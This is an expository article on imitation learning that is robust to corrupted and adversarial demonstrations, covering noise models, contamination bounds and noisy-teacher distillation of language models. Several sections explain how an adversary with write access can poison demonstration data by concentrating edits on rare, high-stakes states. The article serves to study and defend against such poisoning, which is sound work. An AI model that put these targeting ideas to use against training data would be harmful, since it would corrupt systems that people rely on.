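# Imitation learning robust to corrupted and adversarial demonstrations

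## Learning from demonstrations, and why a few bad ones matter

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it where showing the desired behavior is easier than writing a numerical score for it, for example in driving, robotic grasping, helicopter flight and game playing. Training a language model to predict the next word of a human text has the same mathematical form. Most methods assume that every recording comes from a competent demonstrator, but people make mistakes, recording systems fail, and someone with access to the data may alter it on purpose. Robust imitation learning studies what a learner can still achieve when some of the recordings in its training data are wrong. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, small changes to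 the camera images of an already trained policy.

### States, policies and returns

At each step of a task, the demonstrator faces a state s and takes an action a. For a driver, the state might be the car's position, its speed and the view through the windscreen, and the action might be a turn of the wheel. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), and its number of steps H is the horizon.

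Every trajectory has a total reward between 0 and some maximum R. The expected return J(π) is the average total reward over the trajectories that π produces. In imitation learning, the learner never sees these rewards, which are used only to evaluate the result. The lost reward J(π\*) − J(π̂) measures how much worse the learned policy π̂ does than the demonstrator's policy π\*. Researchers call the demonstrator the expert, but the theory does not require π\* to be optimal, and the learner aims only to do as well. R depends on the task. It can be 1 at any horizon if the only reward comes on success, but it is H if each of the H steps can give a reward of up to 1.

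A policy also determines which states come up and how often. A careful driver almost never points the car at a ditch, so recordings of careful driving contain few examples of how to steer away from one. Demonstrations cover the distribution of states the expert visits, which may differ from the distribution the learned policy visits when it runs.

### Copying actions or inferring a goal

Behavioral cloning (BC) treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction, with the state as input and the action as the answer. Given N recorded state-action pairs and a set Π of candidate policies, it picks

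π̂ = the policy π in Π that minimizes (1/N) Σ −log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. The term −log π(a|s) is the negative log-likelihood, or log-loss, of one pair. With natural logarithms it is close to 0 when the policy gives the recorded action a probability near 1. It is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001, and it has no upper limit. The absence of a limit will matter below.

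Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer the goal behind them. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior is good compared with the alternatives, then computes a policy that does well on that reward. The inferred goal can carry over to states no demonstrator ever reached. However, many reward functions explain the same behavior (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them. A bad demonstration also harms IRL differently than BC, because it shifts the inferred goal and can therefore change behavior in states unrelated to that demonstration.

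### What clean demonstrations guarantee

To say how close a learned policy is to the expert, theorists compare the two probability distributions over whole trajectories that the policies produce. Call them P and Q. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|, summed over trajectories τ.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

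D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

In this form it runs from 0 to 2 (some textbooks halve it), and ½D² ≤ TV ≤ D always holds.

Every trajectory earns between 0 and R, so the lost reward is at most R times the total variation, or R · TV, and therefore at most R · D. For a deterministic expert, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove the stronger bound 4R · D² in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. D² is much smaller than D when the distance is small, and a one-step example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the expert always turns left and the learned policy does so 99% of the time. Then TV is 0.01 and D² is also about 0.01. If the expert instead turns left half the time and the learned policy 51% of the time, TV is again 0.01, but D² is only about 0.0001. The departure is easy to detect when the expert always turns left, but hard to distinguish from noise when the expert chooses at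 random, so the learner needs far more demonstrations to rule it out.

Foster and colleagues also give the benchmark against which one can judge any robust method. Suppose that Π is finite and contains the expert's policy, and that all n trajectories are clean. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, BC with the log-loss satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The reason is that the probability of a trajectory is a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy. Only the latter depend on π, so minimizing the log-loss amounts to choosing the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, whose accuracy statisticians have long understood.

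For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is then at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 14% of R, and with ten thousand demonstrations it is 1.4%. For a stochastic expert, the lost reward in general shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

The bound on D² does not include the horizon H explicitly, but |Π| can depend on H. log|Π| grows in proportion to H if the policy has a separate rule for each step, but need not grow with H if the policy uses the same rule at every step.

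Even with that qualification, the result departs from the older account of imitation in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). In that account, a policy that errs with probability p on the states an expert visits can make as many as H²p mistakes over H steps. The errors compound because one early mistake may lead the policy to states that no demonstration covers, where it errs again.

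Foster and colleagues do not dispute that such cases exist. They avoid the older analysis's extra factor of H by counting whole trajectories instead of steps. They bound the probability that the learned policy and a deterministic expert choose differently anywhere along a trajectory. Both follow the same path until they first differ, so this probability is the same whichever one is in control, and data from the expert's own states are enough to bound it. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the lost reward, rescaled to be comparable across horizons, did not grow with H.

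### Why averages are fragile

The guarantee holds only if every trajectory comes from the expert, and under the log-loss even one altered record can do serious damage. Suppose the expert always brakes at a red light, and one altered record shows the car accelerating there. The expert's policy gives that action probability zero, so its loss on that record is infinite. Its average loss over the dataset is then also infinite, however many good records there are. BC therefore ranks any policy in Π with a finite average loss above the expert's, including quite bad ones. Neural networks seldom output exact zeros, so in practice the loss is very large rather than infinite, but it still biases BC in the same way.

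Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, measured the effect of corrupted demonstrations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They kept the dataset the same size and raised the corrupted share to as much as 20%. Across 20 trials, the reward of ordinary BC fell steeply as the share grew.

If nine records each have a loss of 2, their mean loss is 2. If one of those losses becomes 920, the mean rises to 104, which is far from both the eight good records and the bad one. Policies for continuous actions often use a bell curve around a predicted value, and an action about 43 standard deviations from the prediction then gives a loss that large. Logging a joint angle in degrees among angles in radians can cause such an error, because the value is off by a factor of 57.

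A loss with an upper limit would partly solve the problem. If the learner counts wrong predictions, each record contributes 0 or 1. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, show that the average over all the data then differs from the average over the good data by at most twice the bad fraction, so ten bad records in a thousand move it by no more than 0.02. But finding the policy with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners minimize smoother losses that have no upper limit. In imitation learning, the guarantee that Foster and colleagues state for BC is also worse by a factor of H when the loss counts errors. The log-loss thus gives good behavior over long horizons on clean data but leaves the learner exposed to outliers.

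Statisticians have also long had regression methods that cap the effect of a wrong output. As Lecué and Lerasle point out, these methods can still fail completely when a single input is grossly wrong. In a demonstration, the input is the recorded state and the output is the recorded action, and either can be wrong.

Another option is to keep the loss and replace the average. If we split the nine losses into three batches of three and average within each, the batch means are 2, 2 and 308, and their median is 2. This is the median-of-means estimator, and Liu and colleagues build their robust version of BC on it.

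*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) traces median-of-means through several independent proposals and explains why it works even when there is no adversary and the data just contain occasional extreme values. If the data have standard deviation σ and each batch holds m records, then each batch mean lies within 2σ/√m of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the batches do, and with k independent batches the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8). For a failure probability of one in a million with N records, median-of-means with 111 batches has an error of at most about 21σ/√N. Assuming only finite variance, the ordinary mean's guarantee at the same failure probability is 1000σ/√N.

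Each corrupted record can spoil at most one batch. Lecué and Lerasle ask for at least twice as many batches as outliers, but with exactly twice as many, half the batches could be spoiled if each outlier landed in a different one, so it is safer to add one more. For a fixed number of records, more outliers therefore mean smaller batches. If 1% of 10,000 records are bad, there are 100 outliers, and the records are split into 201 batches of just under fifty. If 10% are bad, the batches shrink to about five records each, and their means become noisy.

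Using batches of one would give the plain median loss, which can be low even when the average loss is high. For example, a policy that predicts well on 60% of the records and disastrously on the rest has an excellent median loss.

The usual measure of such resistance is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1968. It is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of N values it is 1/(N + 1) if the adversary adds a record and 1/N if the adversary replaces one, since a single value suffices in both cases. For the median it is one half. In the nine-loss example, median-of-means with three batches withstands any one replacement, but two replacements in different batches defeat it. (What exactly an adversary may do to the data needs a definition of its own, and results under different definitions are not interchangeable.)

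A high breakdown point alone doesn't make an estimator good. Lecué and Lerasle note that constant estimators have a breakdown point of 1, and this includes one that returns 7 whatever the data. They propose instead counting how many outliers it takes to spoil an estimator's accuracy.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, raise a different objection, that the classical breakdown point is too pessimistic because it concerns only unlimited damage. Their version is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate by an amount chosen in advance. For example, the nine losses 1 through 9 have median 5. Sending the median to infinity takes five replacements, but moving it to 6 takes one, and moving it to 9 takes four.

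A fixed threshold is the more natural choice for policies. Lost reward cannot exceed R, so bad demonstrations cannot drive it to infinity, and an adversary can do harm with a finite loss. Someone relying on a learned policy wants to know how many demonstrations an adversary must change to reduce its return by, say, a tenth.

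## Choosing a model of corruption: careless demonstrators or a worst case

Bad demonstrations can come from honest mistakes or from an adversary who chooses which demonstrations to change. To prove that a learner copes with them, researchers must first state which errors can occur, and they do this in two ways. A demonstrator-noise model describes errors as a random process, with a formula for how often each wrong action appears. A worst-case contamination model limits only how much of the data is wrong, and the wrong data can be anything.

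A learner can recover more from the same bad data if it has a correct formula for the errors, but if the formula is wrong, it learns the wrong thing, usually without any warning.

### Careless demonstrators

The simplest formula assumes uniform random errors. At each step the demonstrator follows the clean policy π\* with probability 1 − η, and otherwise picks blindly among the |A| available actions (the right one included). The recorded actions then follow

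π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) π\*(a|s) + η/|A|.

This model fits errors unrelated to the task, such as typing errors or flipped bits in a log file. A learner that knows η can correct for the noise by subtracting η/|A| from each observed frequency and dividing by 1 − η. Even without knowing η, it can rely on the ranking of actions by frequency, because the errors add the same amount to each action's frequency. For any η below 1, with enough records of a state, the action recorded most often there is the expert's most frequent action.

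People usually take more care when more is at stake, which uniform errors ignore. In the Boltzmann-rational model, costly mistakes are rarer. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s. Then

π_β(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and at large β it almost always picks the best action. Suppose β = 1. If two lanes differ by 0.1 in expected reward, the demonstrator takes the worse lane about 90% as often as the better one. If accelerating at a red light has an expected reward 10 lower than braking, the demonstrator accelerates about once for every 22,000 times it brakes.

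The demonstrator's mistakes reveal how much better one action is than another, which makes this model attractive for IRL. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies equals β times the difference in their Q values, so a 75 to 25 split means a difference of 1.1/β. A flawless demonstrator would reveal only which action is better. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) describes maximum-entropy IRL, which applies a similar exponential rule to whole trajectories, as a way to handle noise and suboptimality in human behavior. The model fits hesitation between options of nearly equal value but not a bad habit, such as always rolling through stop signs, because it assumes that the best action is also the most frequent one in every state.

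A third possibility is that the demonstrator is reliable apart from a few lapses. Attach to each record i an unobserved variable zᵢ, and assume that

aᵢ follows π\*(·|sᵢ) if zᵢ = 0 and some other distribution if zᵢ ≠ 0, with zᵢ = 0 for most records.

With sparse errors, the learner tries to find out which records are wrong, whereas the uniform model gives it only an overall error rate. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give each expert action a reliability variable with a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Their algorithm estimates these variables along with the reward, so it can identify and remove noisy actions as it learns. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on synthetic data and real vehicle routes. The method would probably work less well when the lapses resemble one another, because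 a detour that a delivery driver makes for coffee every morning looks like a preference.

Some methods try not to rely on a single formula for the noise. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021) recast imitation as classification with a symmetric loss, in which the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant. They claim robustness without strict assumptions about the noise distribution, which is a weaker claim than robustness to an adversary.

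### Worst cases

The statistician Peter Huber's contamination model keeps the randomness but leaves its form open. Each record comes independently from

(1 − ε) P + ε Z,

where P is the distribution of clean records and Z is any distribution whatever. Uniform errors in a single state are the special case in which ε = η and the learner knows Z. If it does not know Z, it can infer only that the distribution it samples from lies within total variation ε of the clean one. Huber contamination describes a bad source mixed in with good ones, for example a few cars with miscalibrated steering sensors in a large fleet.

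The strongest of the models in common use is replacement by an adversary who has seen the data. It starts from a clean dataset x₁, …, x_N. The adversary inspects all of it, picks any εN records and overwrites them as it likes, so that the learner receives x′₁, …, x′_N with

xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ for at most εN values of i.

Liu and colleagues use this definition for state-action pairs, with ε below one half. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies it to records that also contain rewards. In practice, the adversary is someone with write access to the dataset, such as an insider or an intruder on the server. The learner is guaranteed only that the clean dataset differs from the one it received in at most εN places, so a conclusion is safe only if it holds for every dataset within that limit.

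The main difference between replacement and Huber contamination is that a replacement adversary can choose which good demonstrations to remove. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 driving recordings show a recovery from a skid. Under Huber contamination at ε = 1% of recordings, bad recordings displace good ones at random, so almost all of the recoveries survive on average. An adversary who may replace 1% of the recordings can overwrite all 50 recoveries and still has 50 replacements left.

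### One state with five actions

Suppose five actions are available in a state and the expert always takes the same one. Under uniform errors at η = 0.6, that action still makes up 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 52% of the records, and each of the other four makes up 12%. With only 50 records of the state, the chance that another action ties with the expert's or overtakes it is at most about 0.2%, by a standard Chernoff bound. Taking the most frequent action is therefore very reliable, even though most of the records come from the noise distribution.

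Now suppose there are 100 records of the state, 50 showing a left turn and 50 a right turn, and an adversary controls half of them. The expert may always turn left and the adversary may have planted the right turns, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same dataset, so no algorithm can tell them apart. More data does not help if the adversary still controls half of it.

The share of wrong records is nearly the same in both cases, 48% and 50%. But random errors spread over four wrong actions, while the adversary puts all of its errors on one.

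An adversary can corrupt half the records of one state by changing a small part of the dataset. If the state accounts for 200 of 10,000 pairs, an adversary who can replace 1% of all pairs can replace 100 of those 200. Zhang and colleagues generalize this argument. With S states and A actions, at least one state-action pair accounts for no more than 1/(SA) of the records, so an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the dataset can concentrate on that pair and corrupt up to SAε of its records. In their construction, the adversary needs to know only where the data are sparse and does not need to see the dataset.

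Under Boltzmann noise, errors are rarest in the states where they do the most harm, which are the states an adversary would target. At the red light, where an error lowers the reward by 10, a Boltzmann-rational driver almost never makes one. An adversary who wants to cause accidents will use its budget on that state and ignore the choice of lane. This corruption also misleads a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise. A hundred accelerations at red lights would be extremely unlikely under the true reward, so the learner fits a reward that barely penalizes accelerating there.

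### A rate of what?

A corruption rate of 1% is ambiguous unless we specify what it is a percentage of. Suppose we have 1,000 trajectories with H = 100 steps each, for a total of 100,000 state-action pairs. If the demonstrator errs independently with probability 1% at every step, then about 37% of the trajectories (0.99¹⁰⁰) are free of error. An adversary who controls 1% of the pairs can change 1,000 of them, which is enough to alter one step in every trajectory or replace ten whole trajectories. An adversary who controls 1% of the trajectories can also replace ten, but must leave the other 990 unchanged.

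A guarantee for 1% of pairs therefore covers an adversary who controls 1% of equally long trajectories, but the reverse does not hold, because an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the pairs can corrupt up to a fraction Hε of the trajectories. With H = 100 and ε = 1%, that can be every trajectory, which leaves a method that discards bad trajectories with no good ones to keep. Where many people supply the data, one person may contribute many trajectories, so it makes more sense to count contributors.

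It also matters whether an error enters during or after the demonstration. If someone edits an action in a stored trajectory, the states that follow are still the ones the expert reached. If the demonstrator makes the same mistake while driving, the car goes the wrong way, and the rest of the recording continues from there.

### Mistakes the demonstrator acts on

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyze mistakes that the demonstrator acts on. Their expert follows

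π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) π\*(a|s) + η ν(a|s),

where the noise distribution ν can differ from state to state and from step to step. The learner never sees the clean expert π\*, yet the aim is to earn as much reward as π\* would. Their main application is a language model that learns from a stronger one. The state is then the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The stronger model mostly knows the right continuation but sometimes writes a wrong token, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that.

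The analysis first assumes that the learner knows both η and ν, which is unrealistic but removes any uncertainty about the noise. BC can then be modified to score each candidate π by the log-loss of its noisy version, (1 − η)π + ην. The maximum-likelihood argument for clean data still applies, and it shows that the noisy version of the chosen policy produces nearly the same trajectories as the noisy expert.

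Unfortunately, two noisy policies can produce nearly identical trajectories even when the clean policies behind them behave quite differently. For deterministic policies, Sriraman and colleagues prove that

D²(clean) ≤ 4 (1 − η)^−(H+2) · D²(noisy),

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectories, without and with noise. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows by the same factor. At H = 100 the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) is only 2.8 for η = 0.01, but it is about 46,000 for η = 0.1 and more than seven billion for η = 0.2. Noise is therefore cheap while η stays below about 1/H and ruinous soon after.

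A simple task shows that cleverer algorithms cannot avoid this. The task is a corridor of H steps. At each step, one action leads onward and any other leads to a dead end, where nothing more happens. Two candidate policies agree on every step except the last, where one goes left and the other goes right. When noise replaces an action before the last step, the replacement always leads to a dead end. At the last step, the replacement is left or right with equal probability.

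With H = 100 and η = 0.1, a recording reaches the last step with probability 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1 in 34,000. All the other recordings look the same whichever candidate is the expert, so no offline method can use them to identify the expert, even if it knows the noise exactly. This lower bound contains the factor (1 − η)^−(H+1). The corresponding factor in the upper bound is only 1.11 times as large at this noise rate.

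A stochastic expert makes matters worse. Suppose one candidate never takes a certain action and the other takes it 1% of the time. Three hundred clean records distinguish them with about 95% confidence. Now let half the records come from a coin flip that picks this action half the time. It then appears in 25% of the records under one candidate and 25.5% under the other, and telling those apart takes tens of thousands of records. Sriraman and colleagues capture the effect with a number κ such that, for every action that either policy uses,

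ν(a|s) ≤ κ (π\*(a|s) + π(a|s)).

For deterministic policies, κ = 1 always works, but the coin-flip example needs κ = 50. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to 1 + ηκ, in addition to the exponential factor.

### Asking the expert at the learner's own states

The problem largely disappears if the learner can query the expert. The learner runs its own policy and, at every state it visits, asks the noisy expert which action to take. It records the answer without executing it, so a wrong answer cannot lead the run into a dead end.

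In the corridor, both candidates agree until the last step, so the learner reaches that step on every run. The expert's answer there is right with probability 0.95, and the majority of three answers is right more than 99% of the time. For deterministic policies in general, comparing the candidates using the expert's answers at the learner's own states reduces the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) to (1 − η)^−2, which is 1.23 at η = 0.1 for any horizon. By contrast, Foster and colleagues found that this kind of interaction cannot improve on BC in the worst case when the expert is clean.

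A small distance between noisy answers thus implies a small distance between clean policies, but the learner still needs a way to make the first distance small. Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm, NAIL, that keeps a weight for every candidate policy. In each round it runs the weighted mixture of candidates, collects the noisy expert's answers, and raises the weights of the candidates whose noisy versions make those answers likely. To bring D² down to a target t, it needs on the order of

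H² log|Π| / ((1 − η)² t²)

rounds, for any known noise and any expert in Π. The growth with H is no longer exponential, though H² is not small either. Ignoring constants and the common factor log|Π|, at H = 100 and η = 0.1 this comes to about 12,000/t², against 46,000/t for offline learning from a deterministic expert. At this noise rate the online guarantee is better only for rough targets, with t above about 0.27. At η = 0.2 the online figure is still only about 16,000/t², while the offline one is in the billions. Sriraman and colleagues also give a method that does not depend on H when κ is bounded, but the number of rounds then grows with |Π| itself instead of its logarithm, which is hopeless for a million candidates.

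### When nobody knows the noise

In practice the learner is not given η and ν, and without them it may be unable to tell noise from variety in the expert's own behavior. For example, in the earlier five-action state, one action might have a frequency of 52% and each of the others 12%. Even with unlimited data, the learner could not tell whether these frequencies come from a deterministic expert with uniform noise at η = 0.6, or from an expert who takes the main action 60% of the time and each other action 10% of the time, with uniform noise at η = 0.2.

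Sriraman and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic and that ν never gives any single action more than probability ρ. The expert's action then appears with probability at least 1 − η and any other action with probability at most ηρ. The expert's action is certain to be the most frequent if 1 − η > ηρ, that is, if

η(1 + ρ) < 1.

If the noise spreads evenly over five actions, ρ is 0.2 and η can be as high as 0.83. If the learner knows that the noise is uniform, η can take any value below 1, because the learner can then assume that the noise sometimes produces the expert's action too. If all the noise could fall on one wrong action, ρ is 1 and the limit is one half, the same as for the adversary in the five-action state. Within a single state, noise of unknown form is therefore close to a worst case.

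Their second algorithm, NAILGUN, needs only ρ and an upper limit α on the noise rate, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. It always takes the action whose supporting candidates have the most total weight, and raises a candidate's weight by a fixed factor each time the candidate agrees with the expert's answer. It needs about log|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² t) rounds, an expression that does not include the horizon. The noise multiplies the number of rounds by about 13 when α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2, and by 100 when α = 0.45 and ρ = 1, where α(1 + ρ) is much closer to 1.

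### Two experiments with language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models. They compared BC with on-policy distillation, an existing technique in which a student model writes text and learns from a teacher model's evaluation of each next token. In the standard form, the student samples its text at random. In the versions derived from their theory, the student writes greedily, always choosing its most probable token, so that randomness does not spoil the text the teacher evaluates. These versions replace the candidate weights with ordinary gradient descent.

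One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out every running sum. The teacher was nearly perfect, but at each step the experimenters replaced its token, with probability η = 0.2, by a random digit. After the first wrong sum, every later token was random. This is a harsh form of noise, and the experimenters estimated that only 0.29% of the offline examples, or about 9,000 out of three million, stayed clean. BC learned nothing useful, and neither did standard distillation after more than a million expert interactions. Both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy, though BC learned fastest when there was no noise.

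The failure of standard distillation shows that consulting the teacher on the student's own text is not always enough. Here the teacher's feedback became random whenever the student's running sum was wrong, so a student that sampled its tokens kept asking about text on which the feedback was useless. The failure is partly due to how the experimenters built the noise, and standard distillation could well do better with milder noise. In shorter or less noisy versions of the task, a little noise sometimes even helped BC, probably because the student saw what happens after a mistake.

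The other task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was one with 270 million. This time the noise came from the sampling temperature. The model divides its scores for the next token by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature corresponds to a lower β in the Boltzmann formula. The teacher solved about 60% of the problems at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it often wrote gibberish and solved none.

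BC and both forms of standard distillation ended with zero accuracy after training on the gibberish, down from the student's initial 9%. The greedy version that learns from the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student proposes still improved. The paper is inconsistent about the greedy version that learns to predict tokens sampled from the teacher. The main text counts this version among the failures, but the appendix reports that it also surpassed the untrained student. Changing the temperature does not mix a clean policy with a fixed noise distribution, so this experiment supports the general idea more than the theorems.

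All the online methods also beat BC on GSM-8K with the teacher at temperature 1, which noise alone may not explain. Sriraman and colleagues suspect that the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly, although their theory assumes that it can. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that interaction may let a student much less expressive than its teacher aim for behavior of equal value without matching every action probability. This hypothesis still needs testing on language models.

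### Noise is not always the easier case

A method built for an adversary can fail on honest mistakes, as the corridor shows. With H still at 100, consider three kinds of corruption, each at a rate of 10%. If an adversary replaces 10% of the trajectories, the other 90% reach the last step without error, and a simple majority gives the right answer. If the demonstrator errs at random at 10% of the steps, only one recording in 34,000 reaches the last step. If an adversary may change 10% of the pairs, it can alter ten steps per trajectory, which is enough to swap the last action in every one, and no number of recordings will help. The random errors are far harder to handle than the replaced trajectories but easier than the altered pairs.

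Raising the assumed corruption rate to cover the noise does not solve this. With an error rate of 1% per step, 63% of trajectories of length 100 contain an error, and robust methods that classify whole trajectories as clean or corrupted generally need a clean majority. When the demonstrator executes the noisy actions and the horizon is long, being able to query the expert helps more than a stronger worst-case guarantee. Querying is not possible with archived recordings, and it does not help if the demonstrator lies when asked.

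The table below matches each model to the failure it describes. Two rows can apply at once, as when careless drivers' recordings are stored on a poorly protected server. In that case, a guarantee for one row does not cover the other.

| What may have gone wrong | Model | What to limit | What the learner can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips unrelated to the task | Uniform random errors | η per step | The expert's most frequent action in each well-covered state | Recordings of long tasks may seldom reach the states that matter |
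| Less care when little is at stake | Boltzmann-rational errors | β, which sets how quickly costly errors become rare | Which action is better, and by how much | Bad habits and planted errors look like preferences |
| A few lapses by a reliable demonstrator | Sparse errors | Number of bad actions | Which records are probably wrong | Lapses that resemble one another |
| Random errors of unknown form, with the expert available | Mixture with unknown ν | η per step, and ρ for any one action | A deterministic expert's action, if η(1 + ρ) < 1 | Cannot separate noise from a stochastic expert |
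| A bad source mixed in with good ones | Huber contamination | ε of pairs, trajectories or contributors | The clean distribution to within total variation ε | Does not cover someone who deletes chosen records |
| Someone with access to the stored data | Replacement after inspection | ε of pairs, trajectories or contributors | Only what holds for every dataset within εN changes | Undecidable where the adversary can reach half the records of a state |

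## How much corruption any method can withstand

Some corruption defeats every learner, no matter how much data it has. The proofs extend the earlier example of left and right turns. An adversary makes the recordings of two different experts look the same, so the learner fails to imitate at least one of them.

### Two experts behind one dataset

Under Huber contamination of whole trajectories at ε = 0.1, 10% of the demonstrations come from an arbitrary distribution. Suppose one car trip in nine meets roadworks, which expert A always passes on the left and expert B always passes on the right, and the two otherwise drive identically. Clean trips make up 90% of the data, so clean trips with roadworks make up 10%. If A gave the clean demonstrations, the contaminating 10% can consist entirely of trips that pass on the right, and if B did, of trips that pass on the left. In both cases, the data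 contain 80% trips without roadworks, 10% left passes and 10% right passes.

The same construction works for any two experts whose trajectory distributions P and Q are close enough. The adversary needs one data distribution that contains both (1 − ε)P and (1 − ε)Q, so it must give each trajectory at least (1 − ε) times the larger of its two probabilities. Summed over all trajectories, the larger probabilities come to 1 + TV(P, Q). A suitable distribution therefore exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV(P, Q)) ≤ 1, that is, when

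TV(P, Q) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 1/9, so the roadworks example sits exactly at the limit.

To see what this costs, suppose a trip earns R unless the car passes roadworks on the wrong side, in which case it earns nothing. The learner never sees rewards, so either side could be the wrong one. If it passes on the left with probability q, it loses R(1 − q)/9 when A is the expert and Rq/9 when B is. The best it can do is to set q to one half, and it then loses R/18, or about 5.6% of R, in both cases. In general, in the worse of the two cases,

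lost reward ≥ ½ · R · ε/(1 − ε),

provided that the task allows two experts at this distance and a reward that separates them. Such a reward exists whenever the state includes a record of everything that has happened so far, as it does for a language model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that the largest possible lost reward is then exactly R · TV.

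The learner can avoid this loss if it knows enough about the expert beforehand. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) expresses the loss due to corruption as the largest loss between any two candidates within total variation ε/(1 − ε) of each other. If Π contains only a few policies that behave very differently, no two candidates are that close and the loss due to corruption is zero. A large neural network can represent many policies that differ only at the roadworks, so it incurs the full loss.

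An adversary who replaces trajectories after inspecting them can do about twice as much damage, because replacement also removes good evidence. If roadworks appear on 20% of trips, the adversary can overwrite half of those trips, or 10% of the data, and again produce 80% ordinary trips, 10% left passes and 10% right passes. So experts up to 2ε apart are indistinguishable, apart from sampling fluctuations, and the unavoidable loss rises to εR, or 10% of R.

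### Telling experts apart above the limit

When a learner chooses between two known distributions, P and Q, practical difficulties do not set in much before these limits. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) analyzes the Scheffé test, in which the learner finds the event whose probability differs most between P and Q, counts how often it occurs in the data, and chooses the expert whose predicted frequency is closer to the observed one.

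Suppose roadworks appear on 30% of trips. A left pass then has probability 0.3 under expert A and 0 under expert B, with a midpoint of 0.15. Contamination at ε = 0.1 shifts the frequency by at most 0.1, which is not enough to cross the midpoint. For any two experts more than 2ε apart, the probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at most

4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2),

where n is the number of trajectories. In the example this is 2.7% with 1,000 trajectories and about 0.02% with 2,000. The usual likelihood-ratio test, which asks which expert makes the whole dataset more probable, is as fragile as the log-loss. Huber's own test caps the influence of each record and is optimal, but the learner needs to know ε to set the caps.

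A replacement adversary can also shift a frequency by at most ε, so the same test works against it, and 2ε is the exact boundary for this adversary. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.1, no test works below 11% and the Scheffé test works above 20%, which leaves a gap between the two thresholds.

For a larger set of candidates, Chen and colleagues run the test on every pair and select the one that wins most often. With unlimited data, the winner's total variation distance from the truth is at most about 8ε. No method can guarantee less than ½ε/(1 − ε), so the error has to grow in proportion to ε, although the constant is uncertain. The tournament does not transfer directly to imitation learning because it requires predicting how often an event occurs under each candidate. Those predictions depend on how the environment behaves, including how often roadworks appear, which the learner usually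 does not know.

### One decisive step

The picture is much worse when ε counts state-action pairs. Suppose a technician demonstrates a procedure of H steps that ends with setting a valve to open or closed. The whole reward R depends on the valve, and the recording stops before the setting has any visible effect. With n recordings there are nH pairs, of which n show the valve. An adversary who overwrites half of those n pairs leaves as many recordings with an open valve as with a closed one, and nobody can tell which half is genuine. The adversary has changed a share

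(n/2)/(nH) = 1/(2H)

of all pairs. At H = 100 this is 0.5%, and at H = 1,000 it is 0.05%. The learner can only guess, and in the worse case it loses at least half of R.

An adversary with a smaller budget can still do proportional damage. Suppose the procedure has ten equally common versions, each with its own correct valve setting, and H is 100. By changing only 0.1% of the pairs, the adversary can leave the learner unable to determine the correct setting for two of the ten versions, and the learner then loses 10% of R. In general the loss can reach HεR, up to a maximum of R/2. When ε counts trajectories instead of pairs, the loss can reach εR. A pair-level ε is therefore small only if it is small compared with 1/H.

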